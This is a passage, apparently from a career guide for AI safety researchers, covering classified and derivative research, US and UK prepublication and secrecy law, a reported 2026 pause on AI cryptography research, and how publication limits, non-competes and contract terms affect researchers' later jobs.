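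Researchers usually deal with derivative classification, in which a new document takes on the classification of its sources. An author who quotes, paraphrases or summarises a secret report has to copy its marking, even though she has no power to classify anything herself. A single Secret sentence makes her whole paper Secret, so she marks each paragraph separately to show which ones contain secret material. Facts that are harmless separately can also become secret when combined. For example, a list of test dates and software versions might reveal which government system has a flaw.

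A researcher who has used no secret sources may still have to refer her own result to the government. An April 1982 order required people on government grants to protect any result they believed needed classification, as Wallerstein (1982) explained in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*. A 2009 order kept this duty and gave the responsible agency 30 days to decide whether to classify the result.

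Officials may not classify something to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment, and basic science with no clear connection to national security is exempt. But outsiders who want to check a marking can wait decades. In July 1981 the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, produced a volume of lectures, Boak's *A History of U.S. Communications Security*. The agency marked it Secret and set a review for July 2001. An appeals panel declassified material in it under a 2009 executive order, more than 28 years after the lectures appeared.

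American law treats data on making nuclear weapons as "born classified", according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). Such data is secret without any official's decision, even if a private scientist works it out alone. A court used this law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that relied on public sources. The injunction ended after a newspaper printed similar information.

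### Safety tests that touch on secrets

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 questions about building a nuclear weapon, and some of the correct answers are secret. If a government expert marks one of the model's answers to those secret questions as correct, the grade confirms a secret that the model may only have guessed. A list of the steps the model gets wrong would also help a bomb-maker, who would know when to ignore the model. The total score reveals much less, so the government may be willing to release only the score.

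Anthropic has worked in roughly this way with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons. Together they built a filter to recognise dangerous nuclear questions, and in 2025 Anthropic published figures on the filter's accuracy but not the government's weapons knowledge.

How much an evaluator can publish about a hacking test depends a lot on the target. Britain's AI Security Institute could describe its Astra tests in detail because the models had attacked a simulated company network. Publishing the same details about a test on a copy of a navy's network might show an enemy how to break into the real one. Before starting work, an evaluator who wants to publish should choose a simulated target that can be described publicly.

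### American prepublication review

An American security clearance normally requires citizenship and a background investigation. Holders have to report foreign travel and close foreign contacts, which is inconvenient for researchers with co-authors abroad. They can see only the classified information they need for their work, and they must protect it for life.

The standard secrecy agreement requires clearance holders to check when they are unsure whether something is classified, but not to submit every paper. People with access to the most tightly controlled intelligence sign a stricter form. They must submit anything that contains or might derive from that intelligence, including fiction, before showing it to anyone without clearance, even a co-author or journal editor. Under the form, the government has 30 working days to respond. Some agencies, including the CIA, have broader rules that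 cover most of what former staff write about intelligence. It is worth it for new recruits to keep copies of whatever they sign, because they may need them 20 years later.

If reviewers demand cuts, the author can appeal within the agency and then sue. Judges can read the disputed passages, but they usually defer to the agency's explanation of the harm publication would cause. The author has a better chance if she can point to the same fact in an official public document. A newspaper leak doesn't help, because leaked information stays classified.

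The leading case is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had agreed to submit his writing for review but published a book about the fall of Saigon without doing so. The government accepted, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. The Supreme Court still ruled against him, six to three, and gave the government all his profits from the book. The majority reasoned that he had held a position of trust and that the agency, not the author, needed to judge what was harmful. The dissenters thought it wrong to take the profits from a book that revealed no secrets.

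An AI safety paper earns no royalties, so that penalty would cost a researcher little. Losing her clearance, and therefore her job, would be much worse.

Former officials challenged the whole prepublication review system in the Fourth Circuit's *Edgar v. Haines* (2021). They argued that the rules were unclear about what they had to submit and gave reviewers too much discretion to suppress speech. The court upheld the dismissal of their suit. According to Justia's *Civil Rights Opinion Summaries*, it considered the rules "reasonable" measures to protect sensitive information and clear enough about what authors must submit and what reviewers may remove. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

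The court's decision did nothing about slow reviews. One of the plaintiffs, the former military investigator Mark Fallon, had waited more than seven months for permission to publish a book about the abuse of prisoners, and reviewers had demanded over 100 cuts. John Bolton, a former national security adviser, submitted his memoir at the end of 2019. After about four months of revisions, a career official concluded it contained no classified information, but a political appointee then began a second review. Bolton published anyway, and the government sued him but dropped the case a year later.

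Both men wrote long books on politically awkward subjects, so a ten-page paper on AI should take less time to review. But a paper that needs comments from several agencies could easily miss a conference deadline. If three agencies review it one after another and each takes 30 working days, the review lasts about four months.

### Britain's Official Secrets Acts

British law relies more on criminal penalties than on contracts. The Official Secrets Act 1989 covers civil servants and government contractors, even after they leave and whether or not they have signed anything. They can be imprisoned for up to two years for damaging disclosures about defence, intelligence or international relations. Staff of the AI Security Institute are civil servants, and a nonprofit that tests models under a government contract could be covered too.

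The rule is stricter for the intelligence services, whose staff commit an offence by disclosing any information about their intelligence work without authority, even if the disclosure does no damage. Ministers can give written notice extending this rule to a civil servant who works closely with the services. A researcher on loan to an intelligence agency may want to ask whether she will get such a notice.

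The UK's Official Secrets Act 1989 has no public-interest defence. David Shayler, a former officer of the domestic security service MI5, tried to raise one after giving documents to a newspaper, and the House of Lords rejected it in 2002. The judges said he could have asked for permission to disclose the information and challenged a refusal in court. A researcher who published a worrying test result therefore could not use the fact that the danger was real as a defence. The National Security Act 2023 replaced the older Official Secrets Acts, which dealt with spying, and has much heavier penalties for people who help a foreign power.

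### An invented report with secret and open findings

Suppose the medical-advice researcher works at the American institute and wants to know how easily an attacker can make the chatbot give other people dangerous advice. She tests one method from a published paper and another from the secret intelligence report. Her own report has four findings.

| Finding | Marking | What an open summary can keep |
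|---|---|---|
| 60 of 2,000 ordinary answers were dangerous (3%) | Unclassified | Everything |
| With the published method, 75 of 500 were dangerous (15%) | Unclassified | Everything |
| With the secret method, 200 of 500 were dangerous (40%) | Secret | Nothing, unless the agency that supplied the method agrees |
| A hostile state has used the secret method on a hospital's chatbot | Secret | Nothing, unless that agency agrees |

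A summary can reveal the secret result even after the last two rows are removed. If it says that tampering produced 275 dangerous answers in 1,000 attempts, a reader can subtract the published method's 75 in 500 to recover that result. A recommendation can also reveal too much. "Hospitals should check their appointment software" would be a strange conclusion to draw from the open findings, so an attacker might guess why it was there.

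The researcher should run the first two tests on an unclassified computer and write them up before she reads the intelligence report. If she reads it first, a reviewer may reasonably ask whether it influenced her choice of published method. A plan dated before she read the report would show that it didn't. The open paper would still need the institute's usual release approval.

In later work she can cite the open summary and the figures of 3% and 15%, but not the 40% figure, and she can't hint in a talk that the real problem is worse. If a newspaper prints the 40% figure a year later, she still can't confirm it. Her open paper may look complacent to readers who have seen the leak, and she won't be able to explain why.

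### The cryptography pause of 2026

The 2009 order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a weakness in encryption that a private company finds using its own computers is not automatically classified. In 2026 the American government still tried to control such findings.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* openly described two new attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and the other worked on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use. Outsiders could easily check the first attack by running the code to see whether it recovered secret keys, as *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explained. Checking the second needed more expert attention.

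The companies handled later discoveries very differently. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the algorithms, the methods they used and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers can't check these assurances without the algorithms or the code.

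The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), a summary of the New York Times's reporting. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had practically stopped in November, according to anonymous sources in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report. Anthropic still published papers on another kind of cryptography on 30 November, so the pause evidently did not stop every release.

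The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. One of its two sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work. In a similar earlier case, three Israeli computer scientists applied for an American patent on a way to prove one's identity without revealing a password-like secret, and the United States imposed a secrecy order even though they had already presented the idea at conferences. They got the order lifted with help from powerful supporters, according to Privacy Ink's *Zero Knowledge*.

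Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supports careful disclosure but opposes slower research. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that people should trust encryption because it has survived serious attacks, so somebody has to keep attacking it. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. She has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on it. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her point about adversaries in their joint statement, probably to signal disagreement without objecting openly.

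The case for a pause depends partly on how a rival country would make the same discovery. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work. If theft is the main route, stopping the work leaves less to steal. If Chinese researchers would make the discovery on their own, a pause mostly delays defenders. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months and that Chinese models were, by some estimates, only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause used up almost two-thirds of the lead. But a lead in general ability may not mean a lead in cryptography, and the companies could use the time to replace vulnerable systems.

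OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make these decisions. Some of his researchers may disagree, since Reuters' sources described frustration among AI researchers and cryptographers.

### Voluntary review around 1980

The NSA had tried to influence outside cryptographers before, though it had much less control over their work. In 1977 an engineering society received a letter warning that papers at its coming symposium might break export law. The writer turned out to be an NSA employee, though the agency's director denied any involvement. The symposium went ahead, and professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would provide legal support. The same year George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, applied for a patent on an encryption device. He then received a secrecy order that threatened him with two years in prison if he disclosed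 how the device worked. The government withdrew the order in June 1978 after protests.

The NSA also tried and failed to get Congress to restrict publication, according to The Encryption Compendium. A study group of academics and the agency's general counsel then proposed a voluntary system. Authors would send their papers to the NSA when they submitted them to journals. The agency would explain any requested changes as far as it could, and authors who disagreed could go to a committee of five, three of them chosen by the president's science adviser. Nobody would have to take part or comply. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory.

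By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers this way. It raised security concerns about two, and Wallerstein reports that everyone was satisfied with the outcomes. The system was still running in 1996, when the National Research Council found few requests for changes and, contrary to Davida's fear, no apparent long-term chilling of academic research.

Publishing was harder for authors whose employers needed the goodwill of the National Security Agency (NSA). In 1989 Xerox had not published a paper on ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. According to *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, people close to the company said it feared for its business with the NSA, while a Xerox vice-president called it an ordinary business decision. John Gilmore, a programmer who had received a copy from one of the paper's reviewers, put it on the internet. Gilmore (1989) argued that the NSA had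 no legal power to stop people who followed the published rules.

The AI companies in 2026 are in a position much more like Xerox's than a professor's. According to VandeHei, the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models after scrutiny that it mostly kept quiet. A company waiting to launch a model will find it hard to refuse a request from the same government, whatever its legal rights. The 2026 request may also keep cryptographers at a lab from starting a study, whereas authors in 1980 could finish one and then argue about the paper. The reports have not mentioned anything like the five-person committee for researchers who disagree.

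Bobby Ray Inman, who ran the NSA during the earlier dispute, later thought he had worried about the wrong thing. According to *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015), he said he would have been more interested in how quickly the academics could make their encryption available. A 1981 study for the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, had already warned that poorly protected civilian networks could threaten national security.

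### Secret evidence or a public record

Secret work can have more influence than a published paper. If VandeHei is right about the rejected models, a cleared evaluator's report could help stop a dangerous launch, which an outside evaluator like METR has no power to do. VandeHei considers the arrangement smart and proactive. But outsiders can't tell whether the government rejected the right models, and a company that thinks the evaluators made a mistake may be unable to say so publicly.

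Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, as it can at a nonprofit. The British institute disclosed the setup error in its Astra test, so anyone can consider how much it affected the result. If the test had been classified, perhaps a dozen people would know about the error, most of them colleagues of whoever made it. A National Academy of Sciences review concluded in 1982 that "security through secrecy" would eventually weaken American technology enough to harm the country's security.

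Whether secret or public evidence matters more depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether a model's bomb instructions would work may need secret evidence, because no open source can safely settle the matter. So may a researcher who wants to know what methods a hostile state is using. But patients deciding whether to trust a chatbot need the 3% figure, which an intelligence report would not make more accurate.

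## What publication limits do to reputation and later jobs

The researcher who can cite her 3% and 15% figures but not the secret 40% will have the same trouble in a job interview, where she may be unable to mention her best work. How much this hurts her chances depends on who kept the work private and who is reading her application.

### How private work affects the next application

Publication limits can affect a later job search in four ways. Universities themselves cause few of these problems, except in company-sponsored work.

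| Effect | Employers most likely to cause it | Next employers most likely to mind |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can judge only visible work | Labs, government institutes, nonprofits that keep research private | University hiring committees, funders |
| Credit for internal work depends on references | Labs, teams that handle classified information | Universities and ministries that don't know the referee |
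| Readers discount findings from interested employers | Labs, groups that labs pay | Ministries, funders |
| Some duties follow the person | Labs, intelligence agencies | Other labs |

If a researcher finished ten studies at a lab and the lab released four, a university hiring committee will compare her with people who finished four. Universities hire largely on papers and on letters from outside experts, who haven't seen the other six studies either. Another lab can instead judge her by giving her a technical problem and watching her solve it.

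A researcher's former manager can vouch for her unpublished studies but is also bound by confidentiality, so the manager may call her work excellent without explaining what it was. That matters less if someone at the next employer knows the manager and trusts their judgement. Relying on the manager's word also gives one person a lot of power over her career. If she fought her manager over a refused paper, she may later need a reference from that manager.

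Readers have a reason to discount a company's findings even if every paper is honest. Suppose a company finishes ten studies of its own chatbot, five flattering and five unflattering, and publishes the five flattering ones and one unflattering one. Readers see five good results out of six instead of five out of ten. They can't tell which authors would have published their results either way, so they trust all of them less. A ministry hiring someone to draft AI rules will probably worry about this more than another lab will. However, a paper that embarrasses its author's employer becomes more believable.

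This distrust doesn't seem to reduce citations. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers funded by the largest technology companies get more citations than other AI papers. But people often cite a paper because they use its method, and they can check whether the method works. They can't check a claim about an unreleased model or an estimate of job losses from private data, so they probably distrust those claims most.

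A researcher's duties after leaving a job include keeping information confidential, honoring any agreement not to join a competitor and, for some people who have seen secret intelligence, submitting what they write for review for the rest of their lives. A rival lab that hires her may keep her off the project she knows most about for the first few months because it worries that her old employer will sue over trade secrets.

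### Giving up pay to publish

If publishing helps a career, scientists should be willing to accept lower pay for a job that allows it. This trade-off is hard to measure because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom.

Suppose a promising scientist is offered $150,000 by a company that forbids publishing and $120,000 by one that allows it. A weaker scientist, given the same choice, is offered $100,000 and $80,000. Both would lose 20% by choosing to publish. But if the promising scientist chooses to publish and the weaker one doesn't, a survey of their salaries will show $120,000 for the one who publishes and $100,000 for the one who doesn't, so publishing will seem to raise pay.

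Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing job offers made to the same person. He surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral job at a leading university or medical centre, and got details of 164 offers to 66 people. He asked about salary, whether the employer allowed publication, how strongly the employer encouraged it, and whether the scientist could continue her existing research.

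Stern found that science-friendly jobs paid about 20% less than other jobs offered to the same person, according to lecture notes by the economist Heidi Williams (Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*). The gap was similar when he left out university jobs, so it doesn't just reflect universities' lower salaries. Jobs that let scientists choose their own projects also paid less. When Stern ignored who had received each offer, science-friendly jobs seemed to pay slightly more, though the difference could have been chance. Aghion and colleagues relied on Stern's study for their estimate of the pay gap.

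The sample is small, and science-friendly jobs may have had other attractions that the survey missed. The reason for the discount is also uncertain. Williams points out that scientists may accept lower pay because publications will help them find their next job. If so, the 20% is partly an investment, and a researcher whose employer later stops her papers has accepted lower pay without getting the publications she expected in return.

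Scientists also vary a lot in how much extra pay they would want in return for giving up publishing. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for jobs. Some would not give up publishing for almost any amount of money, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would do so for no extra pay. Candidates wanted more if they sought recognition from their peers, hoped to contribute to society, came from top institutions or rated their own ability highly. Those who cared more about money wanted less.

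In an earlier survey, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept at companies that differed only in their publishing rules. In *The Price of Silence*, they concluded that a company could keep its research secret cheaply by hiring people who don't mind secrecy, but might end up with less able staff. They also warned that someone who accepts lower pay to build a reputation may later want a raise or leave. Because the jobs were hypothetical, the answers are easier to compare than Stern's real offers but less certain to match what people would do.

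Neither Stern nor Sauermann and Roach studied AI safety staff, and a frontier lab's pay differs from a nonprofit's for many reasons besides publishing. But AI safety researchers probably also vary in how much they care about publishing. A lab with strict rules will tend to attract researchers who don't mind them, so a lack of complaints from its staff is weak evidence that the rules are mild.

### Papers and job moves in AI

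Newer studies cover AI researchers in general. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) followed the careers of about 150,000 computer scientists. To find out whether a paper helps someone get a job, they used data from ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes its rejected submissions and reviewers' scores. They compared authors whose first submission was accepted with similar authors whose equally well-rated papers were rejected. Luck plays a large part in these decisions. In an experiment at another top conference, a second round of reviewing rejected 60% of the papers that the first had accepted.

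Having a paper accepted raised an author's chance of moving to one of six big technology companies by 2–6 percentage points over the next one to three years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. Among male students, an accepted paper led to more jobs at the big companies, while among women it led to more tenure-track university jobs.

An embargo probably does the most damage early in a career. A postdoc may miss a hiring season if her sponsor delays her first major paper, but a professor with 50 papers will hardly notice a delay. The six companies include Google's parent, Alphabet, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, which may hire differently.

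People in industry who published were more likely to move to a university than those who didn't. But someone who plans to return to a university has a reason to keep publishing, so the papers may not have caused the move.

Researchers publish much less after they join a company. Miserocchi and colleagues found that five years after moving to one of the six companies, researchers published about 57% fewer papers than a comparison with new tenure-track academics would predict. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) used US Census records on 42,000 AI researchers to compare people who left universities for industry with people who moved between universities. Three years after the move, those in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year, though they had many more patents and earned 63% more.

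Neither study can separate papers that an employer blocked from papers that researchers didn't want to write. Counting papers may also exaggerate the damage to a researcher's reputation. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the big companies produced more of the most highly cited AI papers, even as their total output fell. A hiring committee that reads a candidate's five best papers might not mind if the candidate has published few or no others.

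About 70% of the researchers who left universities were still in industry after five years, according to Akcigit and colleagues. Some presumably liked the work and the money, while others may have published too little to return easily. The 70% figure doesn't show how many stayed for each reason, and most of these moves happened before labs tightened their publication rules.

### Google DeepMind's departures

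Zeki Data, a British company, used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Nolan reported that DeepMind hired about 12 people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left DeepMind in the last 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

These ratios are easy to misread because they depend on hiring as much as on leaving. Suppose two companies each start the year with 100 people and lose 10 of them. If one doubles in size, it has to hire 110 people, or 11 for each person who left. If the other grows by 10%, it hires 20, or two for each, even though staff at both companies are equally likely to leave. Anthropic's ratio of 22 to 1 in 2025 therefore partly reflects its rapid growth. The final DeepMind figure covers an unfinished quarter, since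 Zeki collected the data in August.

Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the decline coincided with DeepMind's stricter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers suggested that the rules had made DeepMind less attractive. Carlini's complaint fits this explanation. So does DeepMind's loss of expertise in language models, since the reported embargo covered strategic papers on generative AI. Specialists in language and multimodal models made up 19.2% of the people who left and 15.6% of those who joined. But rival labs also pay the most for those specialists.

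The five current and former employees who spoke to Nolan gave other reasons: large cash offers, shares in companies about to go public, low morale and frustration over Google's position in the AI race. The article also describes researchers as unhappy with the shift from open-ended science to products.

Several of these causes predate the rules the Financial Times reported in spring 2025. *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind* (Smith, 2023) described researchers who left because of the product focus or because they could move faster at a start-up. An investor said recruiters were promising salaries of $700,000 or $800,000. Sixteen former employees had founded companies in the previous year, up from seven the year before.

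Where people went isn't clear evidence that they left over publishing either. Anthropic may be freer for safety researchers, but OpenAI's former staff have made similar complaints about review, and a researcher who cared mainly about publishing could have chosen a university. A better test would compare departures just before and after the rules changed, both for people whose papers were affected by the embargo and for those whose papers weren't. Even then, the timing might be hard to interpret, because some London staff must wait up to a year before joining a rival. The rules probably drove some people away, but Zeki's figures can't show how many, and they don't separate out safety researchers.

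### Why well-known leavers are poor guides

Two safety-minded researchers have recently moved from labs to METR. Cunningham left OpenAI over its economic research. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition leads every frontier company to invest too little in safety, and he called it unacceptable that the public can't see what happens inside them. He didn't complain that Anthropic had stopped him from publishing.

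These moves show that working at a lab doesn't rule out a job at an outside evaluator. METR may even value what a former employee knows about how labs operate, as long as the employee keeps the details confidential. The moves don't show how many people applied to METR and weren't hired.

News coverage can make leaving a lab look easier than it is, because it focuses on famous researchers. Suppose 100 researchers try to leave a lab, and good offers go to all ten who are famous but only 27 of the other 90. The success rate is 37%, but anyone who follows the news will see ten successes out of ten. The famous researchers also built their reputations on public work. When John Jumper left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, he had already shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, so employers could learn what he had done without asking his manager. A recruit whose first three years of work are confidential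 can't show that work to employers.

Following a whole group is more useful because it includes the people who stayed. The AlphaFold2 paper has 29 named authors, and according to Zeki, 13 have left DeepMind and 16 have stayed. But AlphaFold's authors are hardly typical, and a group of safety researchers with unpublished work would be much harder to trace.

### Non-competes and garden leave

A non-compete clause stops someone from joining or starting a rival business for a period after they leave a job. California bans these clauses. In Britain, where DeepMind is based, courts can enforce them if the clauses go no further than reasonably necessary to protect a company's legitimate interests, according to Greenberg Traurig's *UK Government Working Paper Options to Reform Noncompete Clauses* (2025).

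DeepMind reportedly varies the length of its noncompetes by job. Former employees told Business Insider that researchers and engineers on projects like Gemini often had six-month restrictions and that senior researchers could have a year, according to TechSpot's *Former DeepMind director slams noncompete clauses*. A former employee quoted in TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* called a year "forever in AI". Some spend the noncompete period on garden leave, which means they get full pay but may not work for anyone else.

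A clause that bars work for competitors may still let a safety researcher join a university or nonprofit, depending on its wording. A researcher on garden leave is normally still an employee, so she can't start a job at either, and she still needs the company's permission to publish. If the lab refused her last paper after a year's work, she then spends a year on garden leave, and her first study in the new job takes another year, a hiring committee will see a three-year gap in her publications.

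British law on non-compete clauses may change. James (2026), in *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law*, reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation on 9 October 2026 and said some companies had gone "too far" with these clauses. Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities* reports that the Budget later that month gave employers little more detail. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects companies to respond with more garden leave. Sizov (2026), writing in Ukrainian, reports that the government has said it will also look at long notice periods. Until Parliament passes a law, a recruit in London should assume that a reasonable non-compete clause will be enforceable.

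### Keeping a visible record

A researcher can do a lot to stay visible while she still has the job. If the company in the medical-advice study corrects its figure but won't let her publish her paper, she could ask to be named in the correction. A sentence crediting her with designing the test would let her discuss a public result in an interview, even if the data stay private.

She could also ask to release the software she used to collect and grade the answers, without the answers. The company may agree more readily once the code has no commercial value. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that industry's share of papers at five AI conferences had fallen, and that the remaining industry papers documented their code and data more thoroughly than before. It suggests that companies may publish material that no longer gives them an advantage. Code is especially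 useful in an application to another lab or a technical nonprofit, because the people hiring can run it.

Researchers who test models before release should ask to be listed as authors of the system card, preferably with a note of which tests they ran, because a university can learn very little from an alphabetical list of 200 names. A ministry or testing institute may care more about the card than about a conference paper, since the card is closer to the work they would do there.

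Reviewing papers for conferences requires no company data. Reviews are usually anonymous, but conferences often thank their best reviewers by name, and the senior researchers who oversee the reviewing learn whose judgement is good. They can later write the outside letters that universities want. Talks also help. She could explain how two doctors should settle disagreements about dangerous answers without revealing how her employer's chatbot scored, though the company will probably want to check the slides.

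An outside collaborator can vouch for a researcher whose employer limits what she publishes, because he has seen her work and doesn't depend on her manager. The safest kind of collaboration is a joint project on an open model. At Anthropic, a researcher could mentor fellows, who usually aim to publish a paper from their placement.

For work that has to stay private, she should agree on a short description with her employer before she leaves, while her manager remembers the project and may still want to help. For example, "Led a 2,000-question test of medical advice that changed a published safety figure" reveals nothing beyond the public correction. She should get the approval in writing and ask her referee to use the same words, so that neither has to guess what the other may say.

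## Comparing offers: questions, contract terms and a worked example

Researchers have little bargaining power when they are leaving a job and ask for an approved description of their work, but they have more while choosing between two job offers. Before signing, a researcher can find out how each employer would treat the particular studies she wants to do.

### The projects and who could stop them

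She should start by writing down the projects she has in mind for the next three years. The medical-advice researcher might list six:

- repeating the 2,000-question test on the chatbot's next public version;
- checking whether a language model can grade the answers as well as the two doctors;
- running the test in Swahili;
- finding out whether patients notice when an answer is dangerous;
- testing a new version before its launch;
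- finding out which stage of a new model's training makes its medical advice worse.

The first four projects need only public or open models, but the last two need a model the company has not released. She can note next to each project the staff and computing power it needs and whom a bad result would embarrass.

Then she can show the list to the hiring manager. If the manager says that four projects would fit, one would have to wait and one has no chance, she at least knows the manager has read it. An answer like "We love all of these, and you'll be free to follow your interests" doesn't commit the manager to anything, and she may still get an unrelated assignment on her first day.

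Next she should ask who could stop each project, at the start and at release. A good answer names a position and a recent decision, such as "I can approve the first four myself, but the head of safety decides about unreleased models, and she turned down a similar request in March." The refusal in March makes this answer more believable. "Nobody would stop you" is a bad answer, because someone at every employer can stop a project. The table shows what to expect.

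| Employer | Who sets the agenda | Who approves release | Usual failure | Earliest sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | Executives and team leads | Managers, lawyers, security and communications staff | A launch takes the project's staff, or an unflattering paper stalls | Colleagues "on loan" to a launch with no return date |
| University | The researcher, within what funders will pay for | The authors, unless a sponsor has a veto | No grant, or no access to the model | Grant applications that describe a different project |
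| Nonprofit | The director, within the terms of grants | The director, and any company that gave access | The main funder leaves, or an access agreement limits the report | Staff reword every project for the same funder |
| Government institute | Ministers or political appointees, and the institute's leadership | A chain of officials, sometimes including the parent department | A delay that nobody explains | Colleagues' finished reports stop coming out |

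### The written policy and the employer's record

She should ask to read the written publication policy before she accepts. Ideally, it gives reviewers a deadline, lists the grounds for refusal and names someone who hears appeals. The employer may reasonably ask her to sign a short confidentiality agreement first. "We decide case by case" is a worrying answer from a company with thousands of staff, but at a nonprofit with twelve it may only mean that nobody has needed a policy yet. "You'll get it on your first day" is a bad answer from any employer, because by then she will have turned down her other offer.

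A good policy doesn't guarantee good practice. NIST had a strong one when its red-teaming report stalled, so she should also ask which recent papers the employer delayed or refused. A helpful manager might say, "We reviewed 14 drafts last year. Eleven came out within two months, two waited for a security fix, and we refused one because it showed how we filter our training data."

"We've never refused a paper" is stronger evidence of lenient review if the team has submitted many drafts. If reviewers refuse a quarter of all drafts, a team that submitted five has a 24% chance of no refusals, while a team that submitted 14 has a chance of under 2%. She can also ask which published paper embarrassed the employer most. If nobody can think of one, authors may be withdrawing such papers before the reviewers see them.

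People who have left can often be franker. She should choose some of them herself, perhaps from the author lists of the team's papers from two or three years ago. It is a good sign if the employer suggests someone who left unhappy, and a bad one if it asks her to speak only to current staff. A useful account describes a particular paper, the reviewers' objections to it and how many weeks the review took. If someone says only "It was fine", that may be true, or they may have signed an agreement that limits what they can say. She can ask whether there is anything they have agreed not to discuss, though the strictest agreements forbid an honest answer even to that.

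Public resignations need careful reading, because the complaint may have nothing to do with publishing. Associated Press' *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports Coxon's charge of irresponsibility. That charge may persuade an applicant not to join Anthropic, but she can't learn from it whether reviewers there stop papers.

It also matters who saw the account before it came out. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of Claude, its AI model. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he said that he had shared the post with both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, and that he was speaking only for himself. He deserves credit for disclosing this. Other people who change jobs may show both employers a draft without mentioning it, and they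 are unlikely to describe a nasty fight over a paper in that draft.

### Getting promises in writing

A hiring manager may sincerely promise a candidate the freedom to publish, but the manager may later move to another team. Many employment contracts also contain an entire-agreement clause, under which the signed contract replaces earlier spoken or written promises. An encouraging email may then offer little protection, so the promise should go in the contract itself or in a signed letter that the contract mentions. It is a good sign if the manager offers to take the candidate's proposed wording to the lawyers, even if they weaken it, and a bad sign if the manager says it's unnecessary because everyone trusts each other.

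An employer is more likely to accept limits on its veto than to give the veto up. These clauses are worth negotiating:

- Reviewers have to answer within 30 days. If they don't, the draft goes to a named executive for a decision. (She could ask for silence to count as approval, but a lab will probably resist.)
- Anyone who refuses a paper has to give a written reason from an agreed list, such as hazardous information or trade secrets. Embarrassment should not be on the list.
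- An attached schedule names the papers, code and data she brings with her, so that she can finish old work with her former co-authors.
- She may review papers, teach and work on open models with outsiders, within stated limits.
- She gets a fixed share of her week and a minimum amount of computing power for her own projects, and some notice before a reassignment.
- Any non-compete clause excludes universities, nonprofits and government institutes.
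- If she leaves while a paper is under review, the employer still has to finish the review.

Other terms rarely change for one recruit. A lab will keep its confidentiality rules, its ownership of what she produces at work and its final say over its own secrets. A government institute can't exempt her from release approval or secrecy law, and a nonprofit can't rewrite a grant it has already signed. She should still read these terms closely, because they may include a non-disparagement clause, which is worth contesting. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed away from theirs in 2024, so a lab would find it awkward to insist on one.

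The most useful clause can differ outside a frontier lab. A postdoc should ask whether she may take her project and data with her when her supervisor's grant ends. A recruit to a nonprofit that tests companies' models should ask to see the publication terms of each access agreement before she joins the project it covers.

A new graduate probably won't get everything on the list. If she can get only two clauses, the deadline and the written reasons are good choices, because they are little trouble for an honest employer and make a stalled paper much easier to recognise.

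### A date to reconsider, and Carlini's move

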